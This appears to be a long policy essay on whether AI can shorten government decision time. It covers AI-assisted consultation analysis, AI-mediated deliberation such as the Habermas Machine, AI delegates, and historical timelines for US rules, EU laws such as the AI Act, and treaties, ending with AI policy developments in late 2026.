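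The model predicted whether proposals would pass with a balanced accuracy of 0.80 from the bill alone, and 0.89 when also given the earlier events that led to the bill. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on proposals that passed and on those that failed. A simple rule based only on the jurisdiction scored 0.86, so the model's analysis added little. Its advantage over a simple rule was much larger in predicting whether a policy would help or harm a group, where its F1 score was 0.77, compared with 0.39 for always guessing the more common answer. It was weak at identifying who would be affected, scoring 0.39, compared with 0.62 for a small model trained on earlier cases.

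The researchers chose an old version of GPT-3.5 as the main model because its training data ended in 2021, before the outcomes it had to predict. Current models would probably score higher, but their training data may include those outcomes.

An appendix describes an earlier system that recommended policies. On 15 problems with three options each, its choice matched the most popular choice of five expert advisers, which were also language models, 14 times. Le and colleagues write that whether the system tracks human judgement "needs a human study we have not run". The main benchmark does use human labels, but it tests predictions rather than the quality of recommendations, which a minister needs to know.

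In another small test in the appendix, a model listed who would be affected by four policies and found 19 of the 30 parties the researchers expected. It reliably found the parties affected most directly but more often missed those affected indirectly, such as hospitals that rely on a suspended AI model.

Carvão and colleagues built their own scoring tool with advice from 24 experts and tested it on 883 further policy documents. It shows which goals a law emphasises, but the user must judge whether the law is good. The tool compares the meaning of passages with descriptions of each goal and doesn't distinguish duties from exemptions, so a clause freeing hospitals from safety tests could score highly for safety testing. An official could use it to decide which of 50 bills to read first, but would still need to read them.

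### Longer laws and more comments

AI can also add to what officials have to read. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Write Complex Laws* predicts that legislators will use it to work on more bills at once and put more detail in each. A Congress that distrusts the president already has a motive to write detailed laws, but until now it has needed people to write that detail. The essay cites research on American laws from 1993 to 2014, which found that major laws were 65% more complex when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency than when one party held both.

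Long laws also benefit lobbyists, because a loophole is easier to hide in a long law than a short one. AI can help readers find loopholes, and it is good at noticing inconsistencies, such as a bill that lists six kinds of disaster in one place and five in another. In 2015, more than seven million Americans nearly lost their health coverage because of a four-word drafting error in the Affordable Care Act. AI can also help shorten existing rules. Ohio has used it since 2020 to revise its administrative code, and the state's former lieutenant governor says this removed 2.2 million words.

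Public comments are open to the same pressure. A campaign that sends 10,000 copies of one letter is easy to spot, and officials can treat the copies as one argument with many signatures. With AI, the campaign can send 10,000 letters with different wording and personal stories. Consult could sort them cheaply, but its main product is a ranking of themes by how often they appear. The government's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* calls this ranking the key driver of policy recommendations. If one campaign wrote 10,000 of 50,000 responses, its favourite theme would appear in at least a fifth of them, whatever everyone else thought. Officials would have to find out who sent the letters, and faster sorting doesn't help with that.

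### Trusting whoever writes the summary

A busy minister will want a one-page summary of a 270-page analysis, and AI can write one in seconds. If the summary cites pages, an aide can check its claims against them, but nobody can tell what it leaves out without going back to the full text, which takes the time the summary was meant to save.

The Consult results suggest that omissions are the more common problem, since reviewers added 19,047 labels and removed 6,498. The Incubator attributes this to people's tendency to include more themes than the tool does, which may be right. The reviewers could see what was missing because they had the whole response, usually a few dozen words, in front of them. The Department for Transport's tool, working without human help, missed about a quarter of the themes people found.

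Ministers already rely on summaries by civil servants, but a minister knows which adviser tends to forget the hospitals and can ask another one. If every department uses the same AI model, the same omission can reach all of them at once. The best remedy is probably a second summary from someone with a reason to disagree. The minister could ask the hospitals' association to use its own AI to write one page on what is wrong with the order. That page adds two minutes of reading and is much more likely to reveal the missing clause than a second request to the same system.

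Legislatures can also create a summariser that both sides trust. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and it wrote about 750 reports over 23 years. A politically balanced board of a dozen legislators approved the reports. Congress closed the office in the 1990s, and Transformer reports that briefings from AI companies now provide some of the advice it used to give. A replacement might cost about $100 million a year. AI could make such an office much more productive, but its value would come mostly from its independence.

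### The risks of adopting AI slowly or in a hurry

A government that avoids these tools widens the speed gaps that Sandberg describes. Its officials may be unable to test new models, and would then have to rely on the companies they regulate to explain what the technology does. Power may also shift within government towards whichever agency adopts AI first, because it can take on more work than the others.

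An agency that puts off using AI for years may end up adopting it hastily in a crisis, when it has a strong incentive to buy the most capable system available and skip the testing. By then the systems will be more powerful, and the agency will have fewer staff who understand them and less leverage over the seller. Whoever controls or has tampered with the system could influence decisions across the government, and officials who depend on one company's model may hesitate to regulate that company.

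The two dangers call for many of the same measures. Technical staff can choose better tools and notice when one goes wrong. Faster purchasing helps if agencies save time by reusing each other's security tests rather than skipping them. An office that starts by using a tool on minor matters has time to learn the tool's usual mistakes before it has to use it during a grid attack. An agency can also arrange in advance to borrow experts in an emergency.

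Britain is adopting Consult at a moderate pace. According to the UK Government's *Innovation and prototyping*, the tool has supported 38 live consultations in ten departments since its first live test in February 2025. Britain holds about 600 consultations a year, so that is no more than one in 20 of those held in that time. The UK Government's *Consult* (2026) says demand exceeds capacity and departments must join a waiting list until a full rollout planned for 2027.

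## Whether deliberation can be made faster

Once a minister has read the papers, other people still have to agree. Deliberation, defined broadly enough to include bargaining, has five parts. People exchange information, find common ground, bargain over their remaining differences, reflect on what they have heard, and secure acceptance from those who lose. AI can already speed up the first two. It helps less with bargaining, and some theorists think reflection and acceptance lose their value if nobody spends time on them.

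### Finding common ground

Exchanging information is the easiest part of deliberation to shorten, since a fast AI adviser already cuts the wait for an answer when a minister stops mid-argument to ask a question.

The main study on finding common ground is *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024). They built a system called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. In total, 5,734 people in the UK took part in their experiments.

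A typical group had five members, who spent about 15 minutes on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote an opinion, on average 65 words long. One language model then wrote many candidate statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used those predictions to run a simulated election and showed the group the leading statements. Members ranked these, criticised the winner in writing, and ranked a revised set.

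The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One member of each group served as the mediator and earned a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Groups chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The mediators weren't professionals, so the result shows a modest advantage over amateurs.

Groups also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of members on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points and a group split three to two scores 20. The average score rose by about eight points, equivalent to one member joining the majority in one group out of five. In one set of groups, unanimity rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Other groups read each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change. The researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards, and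 no real decision depended on those opinions, so the changes might not last or hold up in a political dispute.

The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes. If a mediator had needed five minutes for each of the two statements in a round, the machine would have cut the round from 25 minutes to 15. People spent nearly all the remaining time reading, writing and ranking, and a faster model can't shorten that time.

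The time saved is much greater for large groups. One person would need more than four hours to read a thousand 65-word opinions at 250 words a minute, but only half a minute to read a group statement of the machine's usual length. A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), suggests dividing 1,000 residents among 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would seek agreement at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, then among the ten clusters. If each stage took 15 minutes, the residents would finish in 45 minutes. A million people would need only three more stages.

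This is still a proposal, and it could lose minority views. If one person at each table of ten holds a view, that view could be lost at the first stage even though a tenth of the town shares it. In the 2024 experiments, the statements gave minorities at least their proportional weight, but those groups had about five members and never had to merge with others.

The original team also ran a virtual citizens' assembly in which 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, covered nine questions in three one-hour sessions. Support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, while opinion on Brexit did not move. The assembly moved quickly partly because the researchers left out the fact-finding and expert testimony of an ordinary assembly. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes a fuller process in six middle-income countries, with briefing materials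 and expert panels. An AI-assisted platform managed the queue of speakers and prompted quiet members to talk, but participants still spent about ten hours over two days. Organisers who don't need a moderator for each group can run more groups at once, but each group still takes as long as before.

### Bargaining over what remains

Some conflicts remain even after people have looked for common ground. The economy minister wants compensation for firms, and the security minister wants the model switched off by Friday. AI can look for a deal much faster than their staff can. If there are ten open issues with four options each, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible packages, and a computer can score every one against both ministers' priorities.

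But it needs to know those priorities, and each minister has a reason to hide them. A security minister who admits that 21 days for the hospitals would be tolerable is unlikely to get 14. Delay also carries information, because holding out for three months is stronger evidence that a government can manage without a deal than simply claiming it can. And negotiators may have to go back to their cabinet or parliament for permission to make a new concession.

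Tessler and colleagues describe AI mediation between states as a more speculative use. The states would first have to agree to it, and might use it only in an early phase, leaving the details of high-stakes agreements to ordinary negotiation. Tessler and colleagues also point out that the Habermas Machine relies on people giving sincere opinions, and that repeat users may learn to manipulate it.

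### Representatives that never sleep

With a mediator, people still need time to read and reply. Giving each person an AI representative that could argue and vote for them would remove this delay.

In *Building Political Superintelligence*, the political economist Andrew Hall makes an ambitious proposal for AI tools that would help citizens, representatives and institutions understand politics and act effectively in it. The proposal has three layers. The first would give voters and officials better information. The second would give everyone an AI delegate that could work around the clock to monitor the school board, comment on proposed rules and suggest how to vote, or even to make policy alongside human supervisors. The third would set rules to make these delegates accountable to citizens instead of to the companies that run them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) similarly suggests that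 AI agents representing citizens could bring the law closer to people's actual interests than occasional elections do.

Hall accepts that no amount of intelligence can undo conflicts of values, and Hall's experiments give reasons for caution. AI agents shifted their political attitudes after repetitive work, and small wording changes in shareholder proposals reversed an AI's voting advice. When Hall told a group of agents with different goals to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they did almost nothing of substance.

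Other agents agree too easily. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 discussions in which agents representing simulated people drafted rules for swarms of AI agents. The discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. Vague wording makes agreement easy, since nearly everyone can endorse protecting both the grid and patients.

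*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents write and rank statements while their users are away. Two AI judges rated how readily a policymaker could act on the winning statements, with averages of 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5, where 2 means a direction without specifics. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The researchers conclude that a statement cannot be both fully representative and fully actionable. But the judges disagreed about how much representativeness the specific statements lost. One rated them closer to the agents' views than a plain summary in 26% of its clear verdicts, and the other did so in 87%.

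Anthis and colleagues then made agreement harder by having agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, agents instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less had more influence. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 instead of any of the four other models. If citizens learned this, each would have a reason to make their agent long-winded and stubborn. The discussions might then take longer, and citizens with a weaker model would still be at a disadvantage.

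The researchers also tested the idea on 746 Americans. Each participant tried three ways of setting a budget and rated each from 1 to 10 for satisfaction. Joining a discussion with four AI agents averaged 7.6, sending an agent to the discussion averaged 6.9, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy averaged 6.1. The researchers report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation, but that figure comes from a separate questionnaire. On the 1-to-10 scale, agents closed about half the gap. Fairness ratings did not differ significantly between sending an agent and participating directly.

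People changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after taking part directly and 13.9 after sending an agent. So people may reconsider their views even when an agent speaks for them. But people who divide a budget twice rarely choose the same numbers, and the experiment had no group that only answered twice, so part of each figure may be noise.

Outside a supervised experiment, people may pay less attention. Of the 91 people who submitted opinions through agents hosted on the Habermolt site, only eight revised one. The rest may have been satisfied, but Low and colleagues found that agents working from memory wrote more similar opinions than agents that had just interviewed their users on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. This repetition looks more like a product of the language models than of 36 people's views, and users won't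 notice it if they don't check what their agents submit.

### Why some of the time may be necessary

Better agents might fix these faults, but a deeper objection is that some of the time deliberation takes is part of deliberation itself. *In Defence of Moral Pluralism and Compromise in Health Care Networks* summarises Habermas as holding that discussion makes an answer right, rather than revealing it, and that people must enter it willing to change their beliefs. On this view, a machine could not replace a discussion by correctly predicting its outcome, just as a correct forecast of a jury's verdict can't convict anyone. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs (2026)* reports Volpe's related criticism of the Habermas Machine, that optimising for consensus may conflict with the kind of deliberation Habermas had in mind.

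In a 1997 essay, "What Time Is It?", the American political theorist Sheldon Wolin argued that political time had fallen out of step with the faster pace of the economy and culture. He thought democratic politics needs a leisurely pace because people bring conflicting but legitimate concerns to it and have to work through their differences. Wolin was also defending a particular kind of democracy, and a dissertation by Cane (2018) describes his continual fear that America was losing its tradition of local self-government.

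Opponents need time to organise. The hospitals' association has to learn that the suspension order exists, ask its members how they would cope, and decide whether to fight or settle. AI can draft the association's objection in minutes, but the members still have to decide what they want. If the minister signs the order within the hour, the association can only complain afterwards.

People also change their minds slowly, often between meetings. Tessler and colleagues suggest that an AI assistant could help by testing a person's assumptions in private before the group meets. They warn that the rapport built in such conversations would increase the risk of manipulation.

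Finally, people who lose a decision need to see that they were heard. The same researchers describe a reform of American rules for allocating donated kidneys, in which patients, experts and advocates argued through many rounds of consultation. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the result, but the process took 20 years. Nobody knows how much of that time was needed to win their approval, and some patients must have suffered under the old rules in the meantime.

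Wolin, too, explains why deliberation takes time but not how much time it needs. A filibuster can use up weeks without changing anyone's mind. AI can safely remove such delays, or a month spent looking for an expert, as long as people still have time to organise and reconsider.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra says that even recognising an intelligence explosion would probably take a public argument. Cotra doubts that a government office of 10 or even 50 people could interpret the evidence quickly and well enough, be confident enough to issue a warning, and get anyone to listen. Cotra instead expects a society-wide conversation, like the one about COVID or the weeks of argument after Joe Biden's disastrous debate performance in 2024. A small group entrusted with deciding whether Biden should stay in the race would have found it very hard to end his candidacy. The public argument worked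 partly because it created common knowledge, meaning that people knew the facts and knew that everyone else knew them.

Biden withdrew from the presidential race 24 days after the debate, so a national conversation can sometimes happen within a month. But tens of millions of people had watched the debate, whereas the signs of an intelligence explosion would appear first in company data, which outsiders may see only in redacted form, as with METR's assessment of Anthropic. Cotra would like companies to publish their best internal test scores at fixed intervals, perhaps every three months, and to report how many code changes AI both writes and reviews. Sceptics could then examine the evidence as it accumulated. Cotra names Narayanan as someone whose change of mind would carry weight, unlike a rumour heard in San Francisco.

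### A thousand delegates and one hour

Suppose a government picks 1,000 citizens at random and gives each of them an AI delegate. The delegates discuss the grid order for an hour and agree to suspend the model, with 21 days' grace for hospitals and compensation for small firms. Suppose also that every delegate accurately represents its citizen, which no existing system can guarantee.

A delegate could represent what its citizen thought that morning. It could then trade concessions and vote, but no argument could change its position, so the hour would consist of bargaining. Or it could represent what the citizen would have thought after hearing the arguments. Low and colleagues use a similar definition, taken from earlier work by Jarrett and colleagues, in which representatives succeed if they reach the collective outcome the people themselves would have reached. The delegate could then change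 its position, but each change would be a prediction of how the citizen, who hadn't heard the argument, would have responded to it.

A nurse who wanted hospitals to keep the model for as long as they needed it might learn at lunchtime that the delegate settled for 21 days. The prediction may be correct, and the nurse might well agree after spending an evening with the evidence about attacks. But at lunchtime the nurse would still disagree and wouldn't know why the delegate gave way.

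In that hour, the delegates have pooled what they know and found detailed terms that most of the 1,000 citizens would probably accept, which is more than a minister could learn from a poll. But deliberation requires a real chance that the participants change their minds, and the citizens haven't had that chance yet. They also haven't accepted the result, and the hospitals' association, which had no delegate, may only now be hearing of it.

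Members of parliament also debate most laws without most citizens taking part, but they can change their own minds, they have to defend their votes in public, and voters can remove them. Opponents can organise while a bill is going through parliament. Citizens might choose to give AI delegates similar authority, but this would let AI make binding decisions, which is a different proposal from helping citizens deliberate faster.

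The government would do better to treat the agreement as a draft. It could send each citizen a page explaining what their delegate conceded and the best argument for conceding it, publish the terms for everyone else, and allow a week for objections. All 1,000 citizens can read at the same time, so the group's size adds almost no delay. If 200 of them refuse, the delegates can renegotiate overnight and the citizens can have another week. The government shouldn't count silence as consent, because Habermolt's users rarely corrected their agents.

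Two weeks is probably enough to decide how long hospitals may keep using a model. A proposal to give AI systems the vote would need much longer, because many people would have to work out what they thought before they could tell whether their delegate was right.

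## How long laws, regulations and treaties take

Real laws and regulations often take about as long as the invented 30-month law in the earlier example, and treaties usually take longer. How much of that time AI could save depends on the cause of the delay. The law requires some waiting periods, and some drafts sit in a queue because the people who handle them are busy. Much of the remaining delay comes from disagreement. A legislature can abolish a waiting period, and more staff or better software can shorten a queue, but these changes won't stop people from objecting to a measure.

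### American regulations and statutes

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US federal government for Congress, measured how long 16 important rules took from the start of each agency's work to final publication. It picked the rules at random from four agencies for its report *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). The rules took just over four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission averaged just over one year, while those from the Food and Drug Administration averaged seven. GAO warns that this small sample doesn't represent all agencies.

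Other studies give shorter times. *What Regulatory Ossification*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, gives a median of 13 months, which includes some rules that agencies issued in a single step. It also seems to count only from the published proposal, and GAO found that the work before the proposal usually took at least as long as the work after it. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, from the advocacy group Public Citizen, covers only rules with large economic effects and gives an average of 2.4 years, rising to 3.4 years for those finished in 2015.

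Legally required waits explain little of the time it takes to make a federal regulation. An agency normally has to publish a proposal and take comments, often for 60 days, and a major rule can't take effect until 60 days after the final version is published. The White House also reviews important drafts, generally with a 90-day limit. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) calculates that these reviews took 5.8% of the total time for the most economically significant rules, or less than three months of a four-year process.

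How long a rule takes depends more on its priority than on its complexity. Officials told GAO that rules with a court deadline or a manager's backing move ahead while staff set others aside. Some minor rules took as long as major ones. None of the agencies could say how much staff time any single rule had taken, so nobody can calculate how much of the four-year average was work and how much was waiting. That also makes it hard to estimate how much time AI could save. If half the time were analysis that AI could do instantly, the average rule would still take two years.

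Rules take longest when agencies expect opposition. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace safety, issued only four rules in the period Cato studied, and they took a decade on average. According to Cato, the agency proceeds very deliberately because it knows industry will resist. The agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes took just over a year for its median rule.

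Congress is harder to time because most bills never become law. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *The work of the 116th Congress* counts 16,601 measures introduced between 2019 and 2021, of which about 2% were enacted. The Constitution sets almost no minimum time for passing a law. Both chambers have to pass the same text, and the president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Nearly all the other requirements come from the chambers' own rules, which members can waive if enough of them agree. The most important rule requires 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate on most bills.

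The legislative calendar also affects when bills pass. Roll Call's *Mice, Members of Congress Share Work Habits* (2004) describes research by the psychologist Thomas Critchfield, who found that Congress completes most of its legislation in the last months of a session. Laboratory animals show a similar pattern when rewarded on a fixed schedule. A bill that passes in December may therefore have received no further consideration since June.

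Agencies can sometimes act under an old statute without waiting for Congress, but the Supreme Court has made this riskier. In 2022 it required clear authorisation from Congress for rules of vast economic and political importance. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of vague laws. An agency that stretches an old law to cover a new AI model may now spend years in court and lose. Brookings' *As technology races forward* (2024) argues that the two rulings weaken the officials best placed to respond to advanced AI.

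### The EU and its AI Act

Most EU laws go through the ordinary legislative procedure (OLP), in which the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on a text. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024) reports that laws agreed at first reading in the 2019–2024 term took 17 months on average, and those that needed a second reading took 39. The Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025) reports that 86% were agreed at first reading, which implies an overall average of about 20 months. Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the European Commission, which proposes the laws, held 973 three-way meetings to reach these agreements. The EU's treaties give the Parliament and the Council three or four months each for a second reading but set no limit on the first, when most of the bargaining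 now happens.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, took nearly 39 months from proposal to publication. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and national governments agreed on their position in December 2022. The Parliament settled its own position six months later, and the two sides reached a deal in December 2023, after another six months. Legal checks, translation and final votes then took seven months, until publication in July 2024. AI could probably shorten this last stage most, because the bargaining was over.

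After the Act's publication, its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were not due to apply until August 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that most of these rules were postponed by 16 months and the rest until August 2028. The main high-risk duties will therefore start to apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. The postponement took only about seven months from the Commission's proposal to the Parliament's vote in June 2026. The August deadline was close, and the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the change left the Act's real faults in place and mainly gave Brussels more time.

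The slow start had one benefit. At the average speed for a first-reading law, the EU would have adopted the Act in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Instead, legislators had time to add a chapter on general-purpose models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated in 2026) notes. Enow argues more broadly in *The 30-Day problem* that slow democratic procedures often reveal risks that hasty governments miss. The AI Act only partly supports this claim, because ChatGPT's release revealed much of the risk and legislators happened to still be working on the Act.

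### Negotiating and ratifying treaties

Governments first negotiate a treaty and then each has to accept it at home, and both steps are slow. Moser and Rose, in *Why do trade negotiations take so long*, found that 88 regional trade agreements took an average of 28 months to negotiate, and that talks took longer when more countries took part. Global trade rounds show the same trend. The first, in 1947, took eight months, when the trading system had 19 members. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months and ended with 125 members.

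Ratifying a treaty can take longer than negotiating it. *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain* (Korula, 1992) examined 61 environmental treaties and found that they entered into force for European states an average of 4.2 years after adoption. Another study, which Korula cites, found an average of 5.8 years for a different set of environmental agreements. An Austrian ambassador told Korula that the delays were due to red tape, lack of public interest, opposition from industry, and circumstances that had changed since the talks.

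Korula expected the communist governments of eastern Europe to ratify treaties faster, since their parliaments only rubber-stamped decisions. They took 4.1 years, almost the same as the 4.25 years of the European Community's members. Parliamentary debate may therefore cause little of the delay, although part of the measured time is a wait shared by all countries, since a treaty normally takes effect only after a set number have ratified it.

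How soon a treaty takes effect depends on how quickly governments choose to ratify it, as well as on how many must do so. Knowledge Ecology International's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* shows that the UN climate convention needed 50 ratifications and took effect in 1.9 years, while the Convention on Cybercrime needed only five and took 2.1 years.

| Instrument | Measured time | Waits fixed by law | Queues | Disagreement |
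|---|---|---|---|---|
| US statute | Most bills never pass | Up to ten days for the president to act | Crowded calendar, with a rush at the end of the session | Two chambers, and 60 votes in the Senate |
| US agency rule | 13 months to four years, depending on where the count starts | Comment period, then 60 days for major rules | Staff moved to other work, White House review | Industry opposition, lawsuits |
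| EU law | 17 months at first reading, 39 at second | Limits on the second reading only | Legal checks and translation | Bargaining between the Parliament and governments |
| Treaty | 28 months to negotiate (trade), 4.2 years to take effect (environment) | A minimum number of ratifications | Red tape in each capital | Conflicting national interests, domestic industry |

### Laws made in weeks

Governments can move much faster than these averages. The USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the American government's surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Republican House passed the final bill 357 to 66 on 24 October, the day after its introduction. The Democratic Senate passed it 98 to 1 the next day, and President Bush signed it on 26 October. Many of its provisions came from proposals officials had written earlier. Earlier that month, House leaders had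 replaced a compromise bill overnight, though the Judiciary Committee had approved it unanimously, and members voted on the new text within hours.

One section of the act let the FBI demand business records for terrorism investigations. From 2006 the government used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, which the public learned only in 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the section had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it that June. Haste was not the only problem, because Congress had renewed the section several times before then. Secrecy probably did as much harm, since few people knew how the government was interpreting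 the section.

The CARES Act, the main American relief law of the COVID-19 pandemic, was faster still. President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020. The Republican Senate passed the $2.2 trillion bill by 96 to 0 on 25 March, and two days later the Democratic House passed it and Trump signed it. It created the Paycheck Protection Program, which offered small businesses loans that they wouldn't have to repay if they kept paying their workers. Congress told the Small Business Administration to write the programme's rules without the usual advance notice, and lenders began taking applications a week after Trump signed the act.

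Officials did much less analysis than usual. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) found that only 18 of 55 major rules on COVID relief gave any information about economic effects, compared with 38 of 41 similar fast-track rules before the pandemic. None of the 30 rules for the loan programme did. In 2023, the Small Business Administration's inspector general estimated that $64 billion of the programme's roughly $800 billion had gone to potentially fraudulent borrowers, though the agency disputed the office's fraud estimates. The economist David Autor and colleagues calculated in 2022 that only 23 to 34% of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. They blamed the lack of administrative systems for directing it to firms in need. Some of this waste was justified, since firms could have failed while officials checked their applications, but better systems would have reduced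 it without delaying the loans.

Treaties can be quick as well. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government was slow to warn its neighbours. States adopted a treaty requiring such warnings on 26 September, and it took effect on 27 October (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*). Its members had to do little more than pass on information. States did not adopt a general convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994.

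### Lack of will or lack of time

These cases support the strongest alternative to the argument about decision time, which is that governments usually have enough time but lack the will. In both 2001 and 2020, different parties controlled the two chambers of Congress and the constitutional procedure for making laws had not changed, but nearly everyone wanted a law. Agencies also skipped waits the law normally requires. By GAO's count, they issued 45 major rules without a prior proposal in 2020, compared with three to ten a year before the pandemic.

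Repeals of regulations perhaps show most clearly how much speed depends on having the votes. A 1996 law gives Congress a fast way to cancel a recent regulation, with limited debate and no need for 60 votes in the Senate. Congress used it successfully only once in its first 20 years. In 2017, a new president and the majorities in both chambers belonged to the same party and disliked the last administration's rules. Center for Progressive Reform's *Rules Took Years to Craft…* counts 15 repeals, which took an average of 48 days each. The fast procedure probably helped, but it had made almost no difference until the votes were there. Cancelling a rule is also much easier than writing one, so these repeals don't show that Congress could have replaced the 15 rules as quickly.

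If governments lack the will to act, speeding up their procedures would achieve little, and speeding up their analysis even less. The power-grid minister could have an excellent draft order and still fail because the cabinet didn't want to suspend the model.

Defenders of the decision-time argument can reply that political will often comes only after harm. Congress acted after the September 11 attacks, and governments agreed to report nuclear accidents after the Soviet Union failed to report Chernobyl promptly. For many problems this delay is tolerable, because a law passed after the first disaster can prevent a second. Such a law is much less useful against the release of a dangerous open-weight model, because nobody can recall the model once it is out.

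However, political will doesn't always require a catastrophe. Quorum's *The First 100 Days of the 119th Congress* (2025) covers a period in which Congress passed the Laken Riley Act, on the detention of immigrants accused of certain crimes. Trump signed it on 29 January 2025, less than four weeks after the new Congress met. He had declared a national emergency at the southern border nine days earlier, but the proposal was older. The House had passed an earlier version, named after a murdered student, in 2024, before an election changed who had the votes.

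Political will and time are also less separate than the rival explanation assumes. People often come to want a law by hearing evidence and arguing about it, as the economy minister did after learning that attackers were already trying the technique, and that process is part of decision time. A legislature that lacks the will to pass a law in March may have it by September, after hearings and a compromise. An observer in March would see only the lack of will. But some opponents would never agree, however long the talks went on, and the workplace safety agency's ten-year rules suggest that extra time can just prolong a dispute.

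A survey of European AI experts contains evidence for both explanations. In 2024, 81% of the panel surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. One expert noted that the AI Act had taken years to draft and that many people still considered it rushed. Another replied that law doesn't have to respond to each new technology, because its purpose is to state values that new technologies must conform to.

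The same panel expected politics to obstruct AI governance. Of the experts, 86% wanted strong global institutions for governing AI by 2030, but only 28% thought them likely. Nearly half favoured severe restrictions on ever larger models because of safety concerns, but 9% expected them. Lack of time alone seems unlikely to explain these gaps, particularly since governments would have had more than five years to build the institutions. The researchers link part of the gap to the fear of losing an AI race. Of six ways to keep the AI Act up to date, the experts gave the highest rating to providing enough resources for the authorities that enforce it, which also suggests a practical way to deal with the queues.

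Lack of will generally seems the better explanation of why governments start late, but it explains much less about how well they act once they start. In October 2001 and March 2020, members of Congress had plenty of will but lacked the time to read the bill or to build a system that could tell a struggling firm from a fraudulent one.

### AI policy at the end of 2026

American AI policy in late 2026 fits both explanations too. By 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, each with a power to block dangerous models. None had become law. Bills lapse if they haven't passed when a Congress ends in early January, so their supporters will have to introduce them again.

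Even if Congress agreed suddenly, the rules would take a long time to start. Most of the measures in one of the three, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would start 18 months after passage. If the new Congress passed it in 45 days, as fast as the PATRIOT Act, most of it would begin in August 2028. A regulator would need some of that time to hire people who can test models. But if AI progress keeps speeding up, those people will be testing systems very different from the ones the drafters knew.

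Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, thinks Congress and the president are far from agreeing on what the government's role should be. Baird wants Congress to set up a commission of legislators, former officials, companies and independent experts that would produce a first report within six months. Baird's models are the national commission on the September 11 attacks and an earlier private task force, convened by Baird's former foundation, that published a plan for sharing intelligence within about six months. Congress passed the resulting reorganisation of the intelligence agencies in December 2004, more than three years after the attacks and long after the PATRIOT Act. A commission on AI would be a useful test of whether Congress lacks the will to act or has not finished deliberating. If the commission's members agreed and Congress then acted, unfinished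 deliberation would explain part of the delay.

The White House moved faster by asking companies for promises instead of passing a law. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes as voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before they know what standard to apply.

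The accord's first deadline falls about three months after the signing, far sooner than any ordinary regulation could take effect. The accord also came before any AI catastrophe on the scale of September 11, which counts against the idea that the will to act comes only after harm. But it was quick because only the companies it covers had to agree. Those companies can change their minds without breaking any law, and developers that didn't sign have made no commitment.

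Diplomacy between the United States and China has also produced quick results, though with little detail. After a summit in September, the American government announced regular talks on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards that both leaders saw a need for some "joint guardrails", but did not say what these would be. The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

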